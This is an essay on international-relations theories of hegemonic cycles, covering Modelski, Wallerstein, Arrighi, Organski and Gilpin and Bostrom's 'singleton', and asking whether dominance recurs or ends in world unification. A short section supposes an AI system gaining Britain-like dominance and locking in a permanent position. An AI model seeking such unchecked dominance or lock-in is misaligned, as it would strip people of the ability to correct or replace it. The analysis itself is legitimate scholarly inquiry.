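# Hegemonic cycles and world unification: whether dominance recurs or accumulates, and whether AI would change the answer

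## The question: does dominance recur or accumulate?

Hegemonic cycle theories, from the field of international relations, hold that one state at a time rises to lead the others, keeps the lead for some generations and then loses it to a successor. In the political scientist George Modelski's 1978 version, the leaders since about 1500 have been Portugal, the Netherlands, Britain (twice in a row) and the United States. None of them ruled the world, and each time the lead passed, the world was still divided into separate states.

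Other scholars look further back, over thousands of years in which small bands gave way to chiefdoms, then to city-states and then to nation-states. Some of them expect this process to continue until a single political authority governs the planet. The two camps describe much the same past but disagree about whether each period of dominance builds on the one before, and so about whether some future dominant power will be the last.

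### Hegemon, empire, world state, singleton

Watson (1992), in *The Evolution of International Society*, placed the degrees of control that one state can have over another on a spectrum. It runs from states making all their own decisions to an imperial centre administering everyone directly. Watson thought that neither extreme occurs in practice, and he identified two conditions in between.

A hegemon is a state or other actor strong enough to set the main rules among rivals that remain independent. It shapes how they trade, ally and fight, but leaves their internal affairs to them. Under dominion, the stronger power also helps determine how its neighbours are governed, though they remain separate states. An empire goes further and governs other communities from its own capital.

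Britain was a hegemon in 1850. *Hegemony and Bifurcation Points in World History* (Boswell, 1995) dates the mature phase of British hegemony from 1850 to 1873. According to Modelski, as summarised by Joshua Goldstein in *The War/Hegemony Debate 2*, a chapter of his 1988 book on long cycles, Britain commanded the sea and held a controlling position in world trade, and London had become the centre of world banking and shipping. France, Russia, Prussia and the United States nevertheless kept their own governments, armies and foreign policies.

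Even here, the label can mislead. Britain administered large parts of India directly and held what Watson calls dominion over the Indian princes, so it was a hegemon towards some peoples and an empire towards others. Watson also thought that a small group of states could be a hegemon jointly, and that Europe's five great powers were one after 1815. A few writers use "hegemony" for failed bids at military supremacy, such as Napoleon's, but most use it for the leading state on the side that defeated him.

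Rome in 100 CE was an empire. It had no independent rivals left around the Mediterranean, and governors answerable to the emperor ran its provinces. A century earlier, the emperor Augustus had let King Herod rule Judaea, an arrangement Watson classes as dominion, but by 100 CE a Roman governor ruled it instead. Rome therefore controlled its subjects far more tightly than Britain ever controlled France or Prussia, but it was still only a regional power. Parthia, on its eastern frontier, was independent, and Han China was beyond its reach.

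A world state is a single political authority over the whole world, with no independent rivals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) notes that one has arguably never existed. Wendt's *Why a World State is Inevitable* sets a sharper test, a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. Britain in 1850 had no such monopoly outside its own possessions. Rome in 100 CE came close to one within its frontiers but had none beyond them, where Parthia and China were independent.

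The last term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A world dictatorship could qualify, as could a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. The idea is therefore much wider than a world state, but it is also narrower in that it excludes a world government that a civil war could bring down. This difference matters for any claim that dominance might become permanent, because a power could eliminate all outside rivals and still fail to stay in place.

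### Three readings of the same history

The first possibility is plain recurrence, in which leaders rise and fall and nothing accumulates. Watson uses the image of a pendulum, and asks whether systems of states tend to swing back from the extremes of independence and empire towards somewhere in the middle. Boswell set out a dated scenario of purely mechanical repetition after 1995. American decline continues into the 2010s, a global war breaks out around the 2020s, a new leader presides over a golden age from the 2040s to the 2060s, and by the 2090s that leader is declining and the sequence starts again. He did not present this as a firm forecast, and set it beside an alternative in which decolonisation and the spread of democracy alter the cycle, perhaps as far as a democratic world government, though he rated the chances of changing the system as slim.

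Another view is that the cycles are real but occur along a rising trend. The P2P Foundation's *Joshua Goldstein on the Cycles in Structural History* reprints a scheme of this kind. Goldstein distinguishes processes on four time scales, from fastest to slowest: daily events, long economic waves, the rise and fall of international orders, and the evolution of the world system as a whole. His slowest trend concerns the system's geographical size and composition, however, and a larger system does not by itself give its leader a larger share. Bostrom points to a trend in the scale of organisation, from hunter-gatherer bands up to regional alliances and international bodies, and extrapolates it to a singleton. This trend too depends heavily on what one counts. Since 1945, as Boswell stresses, the great colonial empires have broken up into many nations, so states have been getting smaller while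 international organisations have multiplied.

The remaining possibility is absorption: the cycle runs until one leader swallows the rest, and then it stops. Mathematicians speak of an absorbing state, a condition that a changing system can enter but not leave. Bostrom describes one route to it. An agency with a decisive technological lead could use that lead to keep others from catching up, and a singleton, once formed, might be stable for ever. (Wendt also expects a stable end, but through the struggle of individuals and groups for recognition rather than through one leader's victory.)

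Rome is an awkward precedent for absorption because it absorbed its neighbours and later broke up. One reply is that Rome always had outsiders. Bostrom lists the ways other societies limit the damage when a single state stagnates: competitors overtake it, neighbours invade, people emigrate, better techniques arrive from abroad, and happier societies serve as models for reform. A world state would have none of these checks. It could still split from within, so Bostrom makes its permanence conditional on surveillance and similar technologies good enough to stop internal challengers.

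The figures below illustrate the differences using power concentration, the share of the world's total capability (ships, output, troops) that the strongest actor holds. They give that share, in per cent, at the height of each leadership and at the low point after it. The figures are invented, so only their pattern matters.

| Reading | Leader 1 | Low | Leader 2 | Low | Leader 3 | Low | Next leader | Afterwards |
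|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Rising cycles | 30 | 20 | 36 | 26 | 42 | 32 | 48 | 38 |
| Absorption | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 100 | 100 |

Under recurrence, the best guess for the next leader's share is the average of the earlier leaders' shares. Under rising cycles, it is somewhat more than the last leader's share. Under absorption, there is no single best guess, because the next leader either reaches about the usual share or takes everything. The table places that jump at the fourth leader, but it could as well come at the tenth. If the chance of a jump were one in ten, the average forecast would be 46%, close to the 48% under rising cycles, even though no leader would hold 46%.

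### Why a few centuries of data settle so little

The absorption row is identical to the recurrence row until the final jump, so even perfect measurements of the first three leaders would not distinguish the two.

The shortage of cases makes this worse. Goldstein, in *Defining Long Cycles*, argues that the past five centuries are the only history there is, not a sample from a larger population, so in a sense the number of cases is one. Counting each repetition as a separate case gives at most ten long economic waves, and Modelski lists only five leaderships. The data are also incomplete. Goldstein collected 55 economic series for 1495 to 1975, and only one, an index of consumer prices in southern England, comes close to spanning the whole period.

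Five leaderships can reveal little about a trend, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that leaders' peak shares scatter by about ten percentage points around any trend, for reasons peculiar to each leader. A straight line fitted through five evenly spaced peaks then has a slope with a standard error of about three points per leader (ten divided by the square root of ten). A true rise of three points per leader would therefore be hard to distinguish from noise, even though it would take the leading share from 40% to 70% over ten leaderships, or roughly a thousand years, which would be an enormous change in world politics.

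Absorption is even harder to rule out. Four of Modelski's five leaderships have ended, none of them in a world state. If each had a one-in-five chance of ending that way, there would still be a 41% chance that none of the four did. If the chance were one in two, that figure would fall to about 6%. This record is therefore decent evidence against absorption being the usual outcome for leading powers, but very weak evidence against it being an occasional one.

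Short records can also make random data look cyclical. In *When is a Wave a Wave?*, Silverberg (2005) considers series that are random but persistent, so that high years tend to follow high years without any fixed rhythm. The strongest apparent cycle in a record of such a series tends to be half as long as the record. In his view, this explains why economists with 100 to 150 years of statistics kept finding cycles of 50 to 60 years. The explanation fits world leadership less well, since half of a five-century record is 250 years and Modelski's cycle takes about 100. But it is still a good reason to distrust any cycle supported by only two or three repetitions.

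### Two meanings of "cycle"

Part of the disagreement over cycles is about what the word means. Goldstein starts from a dictionary definition with two parts, an interval of time and a repeating sequence of events. A cycle with a fixed interval is periodic, like a planet's orbit, but if the interval varies, only the sequence defines the cycle. Goldstein cites earlier writers' analogies for this second kind, including Trotsky's heartbeat and the sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein's breathing. Breathing is a cycle even though some breaths take longer than others.

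The claim that leading powers follow a periodic cycle would be bold, because it would let someone estimate the date of the next change of leader. A weaker claim is that the cycle repeats without a fixed period, with each leader passing through similar stages for similar reasons. Boswell defends a version of this, in which the cycle of hegemony is "neither necessary nor set in its periodicity".

The best-known statistical criticism targets the claim that the cycles are periodic. Nathaniel Beck's 1991 paper *The Illusion of Cycles in International Relations*, which Silverberg takes up, accepted as true cycles only the regular periods that spectral analysis can detect. Spectral analysis breaks a series into waves of different lengths and shows how much each contributes. Silverberg applied that kind of test to the concentration of sea power since the 1490s and found that no period stood out,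 including the 110 years that Modelski and his co-author William Thompson claimed. In the model Silverberg prefers, wars and innovations arrive in random clusters and set off life cycles of growth and decline in nations and technologies, a pattern he calls "repetitive (but not periodic)". A leader could still rise and fall much as Modelski described, but not at regular intervals.

Repetition without a fixed period may be too easy to find, because any series that wanders around an average will have stretches above and below it. Silverberg complains that Goldstein's looser definition, taken to its extreme, would count almost any random process as cyclical. Goldstein answers that a single series of ups and downs may well be chance, but that when many economic and political series move together, some deeper dynamic must be behind them. Silverberg is not persuaded, because one irregular process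 can drive another and produce a strong correlation even when neither is cyclical.

*Cycles of the third kind* (1987) proposes calling mere ups and downs "fluctuations" and keeping "cycle" for cases with a constant period or with further properties that call for an explanation. *War Cycles*, written with Beck's and Silverberg's criticism in mind, prefers "tendencies" or "waves". The choice of word matters less than the evidence about causes. Repeated falls from dominance are informative, even at irregular intervals, if each leader fell for the same identifiable reasons, but not if the reasons were different every time. The regularity of a cycle also doesn't show whether dominance accumulates, since both regular and irregular cycles can occur on a flat or a rising trend.

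### The question about AI

Suppose an AI system became as dominant as Britain was in 1850, or more so. Whether it would keep that position depends on why earlier leaders lost theirs. If they fell for reasons tied to human states, such as rulers dying and elites growing comfortable, a dominant AI might never fall. The result could be lock-in, in which some important feature of the future is settled and becomes very unlikely to change. If they fell for reasons common to any leader with rivals, such as competitors adopting its techniques, the AI could fall too, or the cycle could resume with several AI systems leading in turn. Some causes are hard to place in either group. Boswell attributes much of the decline of past leaders to institutional inertia, the tendency of firms and governments to keep using methods in which they have invested heavily, and it is not obvious whether an AI would be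 free of that.

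## The long cycle of world leadership and the hegemonies of the world economy

Most of the theory that dominance recurs comes from two schools. Modelski and Thompson explain the recurrence through sea power and new industries, while the world-systems school, led by Immanuel Wallerstein, explains it through the workings of the capitalist economy. Both identify the United States as the most recent leader and Britain as the one before it, but they disagree about the earlier leaders and about when each leader peaked.

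### Modelski's four phases

In Modelski's theory, one power at a time holds the recurring role of world leadership, which is to keep order at the global level. *The Evolution of Global Politics* (Modelski 1995) describes this role as limited. Past leaders guarded the shipping lanes and suppressed piracy and the slave trade, but they did not police every breach of the peace.

Five long wars decided which state became world leader. According to *The War/Hegemony Debate 2*, Modelski dates them to 1494–1517 (won by Portugal), 1579–1609 (the Netherlands), 1688–1713 and 1792–1815 (Britain both times), and 1914–1945 (the United States). Portugal reached India by sea in 1498, seized a string of bases and broke Venice's hold on the Asian trade. Spain took over Portugal in 1580, and when the Spanish king barred his rebellious Dutch subjects from trading with Portugal, they sailed to Asia and captured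 the spice trade. By about 1660, three-quarters of Europe's seagoing merchant ships flew the Dutch flag. French pressure then drove the Dutch into an alliance with England, which did most of the fighting at sea, and the Dutch neglected their navy.

The Dutch lost the lead to an ally, as Britain later did to the United States. Rasler and Thompson point out in *Global War and the Political Economy of Structural Change* that the main challenger has never won one of these wars.

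Modelski came to divide each cycle into four phases, which differ in how much order other states want and how much the leader can provide. Mandle (2025) explains the mechanism in *Modelski's Long Cycle Revisited*. In the global war phase, states want order but none can supply it. The victor can supply it, so demand and supply are both high in the "world power" phase that follows. In the next phase, delegitimation, security is plentiful and other states value it less, but the leader keeps enforcing its rules. Those states begin to resent the rules and build up their own forces. In the last phase, deconcentration, supply also drops because the leader has overstretched itself or no longer wants to pay for order. Rivals compete for allies until one bids for the lead and war breaks out again.

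| Phase | Demand for order | Supply of order | Britain's second cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global war | High | Low | 1792–1815 |
| World power | High | High | 1815–1850 |
| Delegitimation | Low | High | 1850–1873 |
| Deconcentration | Low | Low | 1873–1914 |

Supply and demand for order don't fully explain the last step. A world in which few states want order and nobody provides much of it might stay that way unless some state is both strong enough and willing to fight for the lead. Modelski argues that opposition starts to form as soon as a state becomes the leader. Sometimes the winning coalition splits, as it did after 1815, and sometimes the defeated challenger survives as a rallying point, as France did after 1714.

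### Britain's second cycle, 1792–1914

Britain entered the wars against revolutionary France as the incumbent world leader and came out of them with about two-thirds of the world's warships. At the Congress of Vienna in 1814–15, it helped create the Concert of Europe, a standing arrangement among the great powers for handling crises. The other great powers largely left the world beyond Europe to Britain, which used its position to open markets. Mandle cites the repeal of the Navigation Act in 1849 and the forced opening of China to Western trade as examples.

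Modelski dates the turn in Britain's leadership to around 1850. France no longer threatened Europe, so the main problem Britain had taken on as leader had gone away. The Vienna settlement needed rebuilding, and other economies were adopting the industrial methods that Britain had pioneered. Britain won the Crimean War of 1853–56, but Mandle counts the war among the signs that Britain could no longer compel other states by decisive military action.

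A world depression began in 1873, and British traders found themselves on the defensive. Coal and cotton stopped being growth industries, and railways made Britain's dominance in shipping less important. Bismarck began assembling the Triple Alliance of Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy in 1879, and France, Russia and Britain built their own alignment between 1890 and 1907. Britain also gave ground to the United States in a dispute over Venezuela's border and avoided war with France over Fashoda, an outpost on the Nile. The Boer War of 1899–1902 showed how isolated Britain was, and Britain came to terms with Japan in 1902, France in 1904 and Russia in 1907, seven years before the next global war began.

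This British cycle is the best documented of the completed cycles, but scholars still disagree about its phases. Mandle runs delegitimation from the Crimean War to the Boer War but starts deconcentration in 1885, so his two phases overlap. Modelski thinks British leadership was losing its legitimacy from 1850 to 1873, the same years that Boswell gives for mature British hegemony. Boswell reconciles the two datings by treating leadership and hegemony as different things. In his account, a state first gains naval and political leadership, which it may or may not convert into dominance over the world economy during the next long expansion. That seems reasonable, but it leaves "Britain's peak" without a single date, so anyone matching the peak to a war or a boom has several decades to choose from.

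### What it takes to lead

Modelski held that a country needs four qualifications to be the world leader, and that together they are enough. The first is an organisation with global reach, which in the past meant an ocean-going navy. The second is a lead economy, meaning one that is home to the newest growth industries but not necessarily the largest. The third is an open society, because open societies find it easier to build coalitions. The fourth is that it responds to problems other countries care about.

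The challengers were the opposite on every count. Spain, France and Germany had large armies, large economies that lagged in new industries, relatively closed societies and a narrow view of their interests, so they struggled to attract allies outside their own region. Modelski also did without a separate theory of decline, arguing that a leader falls when it fails to qualify for a second term. Britain qualified twice, while Portugal and the Dutch qualified only once.

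The naval condition is the easiest to check because ships can be counted, but the winner of a war at sea would be expected to end it with the largest fleet. The open-society condition is much less reliable. Modelski conceded that modern democracy took off only in the mid-nineteenth century, so he credited the earlier winners with "democratic potential", meaning more promise of freedom and openness than their rivals offered. But the Portuguese crown ran its overseas trade as a monopoly, and nobody in 1500 could have rated Portugal's democratic potential without knowing what came later. Because there are four conditions and only five victories to explain, this much room for interpretation makes a good fit easy to get.

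### The learning version and its calendar

Modelski's earlier version of the cycle begins with a global war and follows the winner into decline. By the 1990s he preferred a "learning" version, which begins two phases before the war and ends with the winner as world leader. New problems come up for debate (agenda-setting), alliances form around rival answers (coalition-building), a contest decides between them (macrodecision), and the winner puts its programme into effect (execution). Modelski compared this to an election, with global war as a crude way of voting. The years from 1873 to 1914 are therefore Britain's deconcentration phase in the earlier version and the American cycle's coalition-building phase in the later one.

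His calendar gives the year in which each phase begins:

| Winner | Agenda-setting | Coalition-building | Macrodecision | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 1430 | 1460 | 1494 | 1516 |
| Dutch Republic | 1540 | 1560 | 1580 | 1609 |
| Britain | 1640 | 1660 | 1688 | 1714 |
| Britain | 1740 | 1763 | 1792 | 1815 |
| United States | 1850 | 1873 | 1914 | 1945 |
| Undecided | 1973 | 2000 | 2026 | 2050 |

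The next macrodecision thus runs from 2026 to 2050, though the starting year is approximate. Earlier macrodecisions began 86, 108, 104 and 122 years apart. Counting from 1914, the shortest gap would put the next one in 2000 and the longest in 2036.

Modelski (2005), in *Long-Term Trends in World Politics*, thought the United States would probably win a second term as world leader, as Britain had. Mandle's comparison with Britain before 1914 gives that view mixed support. The United States has a wider lead over China than Britain had over Germany, but it has declined on more measures than Britain had, and China is rising faster than Germany did. Mandle's forecasts leave it doubtful whether China will come near parity in the coming decades, but he still considers a global war between the two possible in the near future.

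### Replacing the war

Modelski thought the next contest for world leadership could be settled without war. He called global war an "entirely primitive" method of choosing a leader and expected a community of democracies to find another method, since its members already settle arguments by debate and voting.

In 2005 he described two ways the contest might go. In one, the democracies stay united and have most of the world's people, most of its military, economic and technological resources, and a majority in the United Nations. An attack on them would be pointless, and power would increasingly mean the ability to win votes in international bodies. In the other, several great powers balance one another through alliances that mix democracies and non-democracies. This might prevent a split into two hostile camps, but he thought it risked large-scale military confrontation.

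The peaceful route depends heavily on deterrence. A coalition too strong to attack has made war unattractive, but Modelski acknowledged that agreed procedures for replacing a leader who has lost support had "yet to be invented". He had also predicted that the democratic community would become the focus of coalition-building by 2000. Ministers from more than 100 countries set up a Community of Democracies in Warsaw that year, but by 2005 he admitted that it was not yet at the centre of international organisation.

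### From failed empire to global organisation

Modelski's theory combines recurrence with long-term change. In 1995 he complained that an account of one leader after another amounts to "an unending treadmill", and he placed the cycles inside a much slower process of political evolution. Each stage of that process lasts about 500 years and contains four long cycles.

The first stage, from about 930 to 1420, starts in Sung China and includes the Mongol attempt at world empire. Modelski argued that the collapse of this attempt showed that empire does not work as a lasting structure for the world. From about 1420 to 1850, the maritime powers of western Europe developed leadership as an alternative and repeatedly defeated would-be emperors. Since 1850, the world has been moving towards what he called global organisation, in which formal institutions gradually take over the leader's informal role.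 He expected these institutions to be federal, with limited rapid-reaction forces, their own source of tax revenue and a way to make collective decisions without war.

This would end the succession of leaders without any leader having conquered the rest. The trend is towards denser international institutions, not towards one state holding a larger share of power. The result would not clearly be a world state, since limited forces fall well short of the global monopoly on organised violence that Wendt requires.

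His best evidence is the growth of international agreements, which he described in *Long Cycles and International Regimes*, published by E-International Relations. In 1494 Portugal and Spain divided the oceans by treaty, an arrangement that lasted about a century until the Dutch and the English overran it. The settlements of 1609, 1713 and 1815 added rules on freedom of the seas, the European balance of power and consultation among the great powers. From the 1860s states began to create permanent bodies with their own staff and members. One of these, the Universal Postal Union, outlived British leadership and had 192 members by 2012. Agreements that survive their sponsor's decline are a form of accumulation that simple recurrence would not predict.

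But they do not show that institutions are replacing leaders. The postal union handles routine business, and Modelski said that crises still call for leadership. He also conceded that world politics since 1945 had revolved around the United States rather than the United Nations. His reasons for believing in the larger process are sometimes weak. For example, he wrote that the cycles would be "meaningless or worse" if they were a mere churning of great states, which is a reason to hope for a trend but does not show that one exists.

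The claim is also hard to refute. Modelski said in 1995 that his model set no final destination, yet in 2005 he called the move to global organisation his main prediction and judged that it was "holding up well". By 2012 he was saying that the transition might not mature until the early 2200s. His theory also allows for setbacks. He used the term "imperial detour" for a turn to conquest by a leader past its prime, and his examples include the Boer War, a Portuguese expedition to Morocco and the Iraq war of 2003. The theory needs to say how long a detour can last before it counts as evidence against the claim.

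Some outcomes would still count against his scheme. A settlement around 2050 that left fewer institutions than the last one, or bodies with less authority than the present United Nations, would break the pattern, because each past settlement left more institutions than the one before. A global war before 2050 would not be enough, because his second scenario allows for one. A lasting retreat of democracy would also count against the scheme, since he expected democracy to reach 90% saturation by the end of the century. A successful world empire would be the most damaging outcome, because the scheme rests on the claim that the Mongol failure closed off that path.

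### Leading sectors and Kondratieff waves

Thompson's main contribution, developed with Modelski, was an economic explanation of the cycle, in which a state rises to leadership on the early monopoly profits of a leading sector, a new and fast-growing industry. Such industries arrive in clusters and are said to produce Kondratieff waves, which are 40-to-60-year cycles of economic expansion and stagnation named after the Russian economist Nikolai Kondratieff.

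In Rasler and Thompson's account, each leader has two of these waves, one before a global war and one after. The surplus from the first wave pays for a navy. As rivals react to the new technology, conflict grows and ends in global war. Victory helps the winner launch the second wave, which helps sustain its leadership.

| Leader | First wave | Global war | Second wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | African gold | 1494–1516 | Asian spices |
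| Netherlands | Baltic trade | 1580–1608 | Asian trade |
| Britain | West Indies products | 1688–1713 | Asian and American trade |
| Britain | Cotton textiles, iron | 1792–1815 | Railways, steam |
| United States | Steel, chemicals, electrical goods | 1914–1945 | Aviation, cars, electronics |

*The War/Hegemony Debate 2* observes that Modelski's first attempt to link the cycles, in 1981, did not explain why each leader should have two waves rather than one or three. By 1984 he was treating the cycles as separate. Boswell's explanation is that one boom leaves behind infrastructure and capital that make the next boom in the same country easier. By the end of the second boom, institutional inertia outweighs that benefit, and newcomers have the advantage because they have less to write off. This explains two waves fairly well, but it could also explain three if old equipment wore out faster than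 habits set in.

The historical record fits less closely than the table suggests. Boswell finds that the first wave usually spreads over two or three countries. France was almost as industrial as Britain during the first cotton boom, and Germany was close behind the United States in steel and chemicals. The dates are also disputed. Modelski treats 1913 to 1946 as a single upswing with the Great Depression as an interlude, whereas most other scholars of long waves, including Wallerstein, call most of those years a downswing. Thompson's own 1984 study found no correlation between the waves and changes in naval concentration.

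Rasler and Thompson make the most interesting claim about accumulation, which is that each lead economy has tended to be more impressive in size than the one before, and that the industrial leaders since the late eighteenth century had foundations that would have been unimaginable earlier. Some of this must reflect the growth of the world economy as a whole. Boswell, writing in 1995, thought the trend might even be reversing, because the information industries were developing across nearly all the rich countries at once. Rasler and Thompson see no reason in principle why a technological leader could not stay ahead indefinitely, but they think imitation by rivals, diminishing returns and rigidity at home make it unlikely.

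### Wallerstein's three hegemonies

Wallerstein uses a stricter standard than Modelski. He calls a power hegemonic only when the rivalry among the great powers is so unbalanced that this power can largely impose its rules and wishes in economics, politics, war, diplomacy and even culture. By 1983 he counted three cases, which *The War/Hegemony Debate 2* lists as the Dutch in 1625–72, Britain in 1815–73 and the United States in 1945–67.

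Each of them gained a lead first in production, by making goods more cheaply than anyone else, then in commerce and then in finance. It lost these leads in the same order, and it was hegemonic only while it held all three. Suppose that each lead lasts 60 years and that they begin 20 years apart. A state that led in production from year 0 to 60, in commerce from 20 to 80 and in finance from 40 to 100 would be hegemonic only from year 40 to 60. It would still lead in finance 40 years after losing its lead in production, and many people at the time would no doubt think it was as strong as ever.

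The productive edge erodes because competitors copy the techniques and employers concede higher wages to keep output high. Hegemony is therefore unusual. Wallerstein's three periods cover 127 of the 342 years between 1625 and 1967, a little over a third. In the remaining years several powers competed, which he regards as normal.

The two schools' lists differ mainly over the Thirty Years' War of 1618–48. Wallerstein gives priority to land warfare, so he treats this as the world war that secured Dutch hegemony, comparable to the wars of 1792–1815 and 1914–45. Modelski, who gives priority to naval warfare, holds that the Dutch had already won by 1609. He also includes a Portuguese cycle and an earlier British cycle that Wallerstein leaves out. Wallerstein has also revised his dates. In 1979 he and Terence Hopkins began the list with the Habsburgs and tied each hegemony to a pair of Kondratieff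 waves, but he later dropped both ideas.

Both schools also tried to name the next contenders, with poor results. Modelski suggested the Soviet Union as the next challenger, and in 1983 Wallerstein expected Japan and western Europe to compete for the succession, but neither picked China.

Wallerstein's scheme is closer to recurrence than to accumulation. He and Hopkins compared the movement of countries between rich core and poor periphery to a game of musical chairs, in which the players move but the arrangement stays. For Wallerstein, each hegemon was mainly a sea power that reluctantly built an army to stop a land-based rival from turning the world economy into a world empire. In his history, as in Modelski's, the states that try to take over the whole system lose.

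### Arrighi's growing leaders

The Italian sociologist Giovanni Arrighi gave the world-systems account a clearer direction in *The Long Twentieth Century* (1994). He described four "systemic cycles of accumulation", led by Genoa, the Dutch Republic, Britain and the United States. Each begins with an expansion of trade and production. When competition drives profits down, capital moves into lending and speculation. This gives the leader a prosperous last phase, but much of the money finances its successor. Dutch investors put their savings into Britain, and British investors later put theirs into the United States.

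The leaders grew from cycle to cycle along with the institutions around them, and each did more for itself than the last. Genoa was a city-state whose bankers relied on Spain for military protection. The Dutch Republic protected its own trade, Britain added industrial production on a scale the Dutch never had, and the United States, a state the size of a continent, added giant corporations that handled internally much of what had previously been traded in markets.

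Each of the four leaders was larger than the one before, which is suggestive because a random order would run from smallest to largest only one time in 24. But the pattern depends on where the list begins. If it began with the Habsburgs, as Hopkins and Wallerstein's did in 1979, the second leader would be far smaller than the first. Size was also no advantage in the earlier contests, in which the Dutch beat a larger Spain and Britain beat a larger France. This is why Modelski treated a big economy as a mark of challengers. The United States was the first leader in the series to be larger than its main challenger.

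Successive leaders cannot keep getting larger for ever on one planet, and Arrighi thought that the sequence might be close to its limit. He outlined three possible futures. The United States and its allies might use their military strength to take control of the capital building up in East Asia, and create the first true world empire. East Asia might take over the leading economic role without the military power that earlier leaders had, and he expected this to produce a world market without capitalism as we know it. Or the whole order might break down in escalating violence. Only in the first future would one power absorb the others, and that would happen because a declining leader refused to give way.

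## Power transition, hegemonic war and the causes of decline

Modelski and Wallerstein both describe a sequence of phases that each leading power passes through. Other theorists use growth rates and costs to explain why leaders lose their position, without claiming that it happens on a schedule. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski started this line of work in his textbook *World Politics* (1958), which deals mainly with how challengers catch up.

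### Organski's theory of power transition

Organski pictured world politics as a pyramid. One dominant state stands at the top, with a few great powers beneath it, then middle powers, small states and dependencies. The dominant state and its friends set the rules for trade, territory and diplomacy and get most of the benefits.

In this theory, a state's power depends on how many people it has, how much each of them produces and how well the government can draw on both. Population usually changes slowly, so large shifts in power come mostly from industrialisation, which Organski divided into three stages. In the stage of potential power, a country is agrarian and poor, and weak even if it is large. During transitional growth it industrialises, and its power rises faster than that of countries in the other two stages. In the stage of power maturity it keeps growing, but its lead shrinks as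 later starters grow rapidly in turn.

Britain industrialised first, so it had a large lead for a while. Germany and the United States followed, and both had more people. A country with four times the leader's population needs only a quarter of the leader's output per person to match its total output, so a small country that industrialises early has trouble staying ahead. In 1958, when China was still a poor agrarian country, Organski expected it to eventually become the world's most powerful state, which Modelski and Wallerstein did not foresee a generation later.

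In Organski's theory, a state's rise leads to war only if it is also a dissatisfied power, one that wants the existing international rules changed, often because others settled them before it was strong enough to have a say. The United States was broadly content with the trading order Britain had built and overtook Britain without a war, while Germany was dissatisfied with its place in that order and fought Britain twice.

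The danger of war peaks near parity, when the challenger and the leader are roughly equal in capability. A dissatisfied state that is much weaker than the leader would lose a war, so it puts up with the rules. Once the two are close, it has a real chance of winning, and the leader is still strong enough to resist.

This contradicts the older balance-of-power view, in which equality keeps the peace because neither side can be confident of victory. Organski argued that a large imbalance is safer, because the strong side can get its way without fighting and the weak side does not dare to fight. Balance-of-power theorists expect the uncertainty that comes with equality to make states cautious, whereas Organski expected a dissatisfied state to take the gamble.

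Organski also expected the challenger to attack, usually while it is still weaker than the leader. This is puzzling because a state that is catching up would do better to wait, and the leader could keep the peace by conceding a little more each year as the challenger grew. One explanation for why they might still fight is that the challenger cannot bind itself not to use its later strength (the commitment problem), so the leader may prefer to fight early. But that gives the leader the stronger motive to start the war, contrary to Organski's expectation.

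### Overtaking without a timetable

The theory does not set the time between one overtaking and the next. Suppose a challenger has half the leader's capability and the leader grows at 2% a year. The challenger catches up in about 24 years if it grows at 5% a year, and in about 71 years if it grows at 3%. The dangerous period, when the challenger goes from 80% to 120% of the leader's capability, lasts about 14 years in the faster case and 42 in the slower one.

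In a passage reprinted in the P2P Foundation's *A. F. K. Organski's Power Transition Theory*, Joshua Goldstein calls the theory "not explicitly cyclical", although later cycle theorists built on it. Silverberg's failure to find a regular period in the record of sea power is therefore not evidence against the theory.

Organski did not expect power transitions to continue forever. He thought his theory fitted only the period in which some countries had industrialised and others had not, and that a fully industrial world would need a new theory. If growth rates converged in such a world, the country with the most people and the best government might remain the most powerful. The succession of leaders would then end with the world still divided into states. New industries could restart the process by giving some countries another period of rapid growth before the rest.

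### Gilpin's sequence

Organski explained the rise of the challenger in more detail than the decline of the leader. The political scientist Robert Gilpin covered both in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). He treated states as if they weighed costs against benefits the way firms do.

A state expands as long as the next step brings in more than it costs, and it stops when the two are equal. Suppose every province yields 10 units of revenue, and the first five cost 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units to hold, because each is further from the capital than the last and needs more troops and officials. The state takes only the first four. It collects 40 units and spends 15, which leaves a surplus of 25.

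Gilpin's main claim is that this resting point does not last, because the cost of keeping a position tends to rise faster than the means to pay for it. In the example, neighbouring peoples might learn to use the empire's weapons, doubling the cost of holding each province. The surplus would drop to 10, and the fourth province would cost 16 units while still yielding 10. If costs doubled again, the empire would spend 60 units and collect 40.

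The costs rise for several reasons. Rivals grow in number and strength, so the leader must spend more to stay ahead. Its techniques spread, and the countries that copy them pay little of the original research cost and have no old equipment to protect. Smaller allies know that the leader will defend the existing order in its own interest, so they contribute less than their share. At home, people get used to comfort and expect more of it, and workers move into services, where productivity tends to grow more slowly than in manufacturing.

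A country can spend its income on protection, consumption or investment. Gilpin argued that protection and consumption take growing shares as a society ages, which leaves less for investment and slows the growth that funds all three. His example was the Dutch Republic, which undersold its competitors in world markets in the mid-seventeenth century. As its enemies multiplied, it raised land taxes to pay for fleets and armies. This pushed up food prices, workers demanded higher wages, and Dutch goods lost their price advantage. The Dutch no longer had the surplus to keep pace with Britain, though they did not become poor.

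The evidence on rising military costs is weaker than the evidence on diffusion. Gilpin quotes an estimate by Harold and Margaret Sprout that British military spending in the 1860s was only 1 or 2% of average American spending in the 1950s and early 1960s, after adjusting for inflation. But the American economy was many times larger than Britain's, so spending grew far less as a share of national income. Gilpin also concedes that defence takes a smaller share of national income than it used to, which is hard to reconcile with a general law of rising military costs.

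As the leader weakens, a gap opens between the distribution of power and the rules, borders and spheres of influence that survive from the last settlement. Gilpin called this gap disequilibrium. The leader can try to close it by finding more resources, most obviously through higher taxes, but these provoke resistance, as the French monarchy found before 1789. Innovation works better but is harder to bring about, though Venice and imperial China managed it for centuries.

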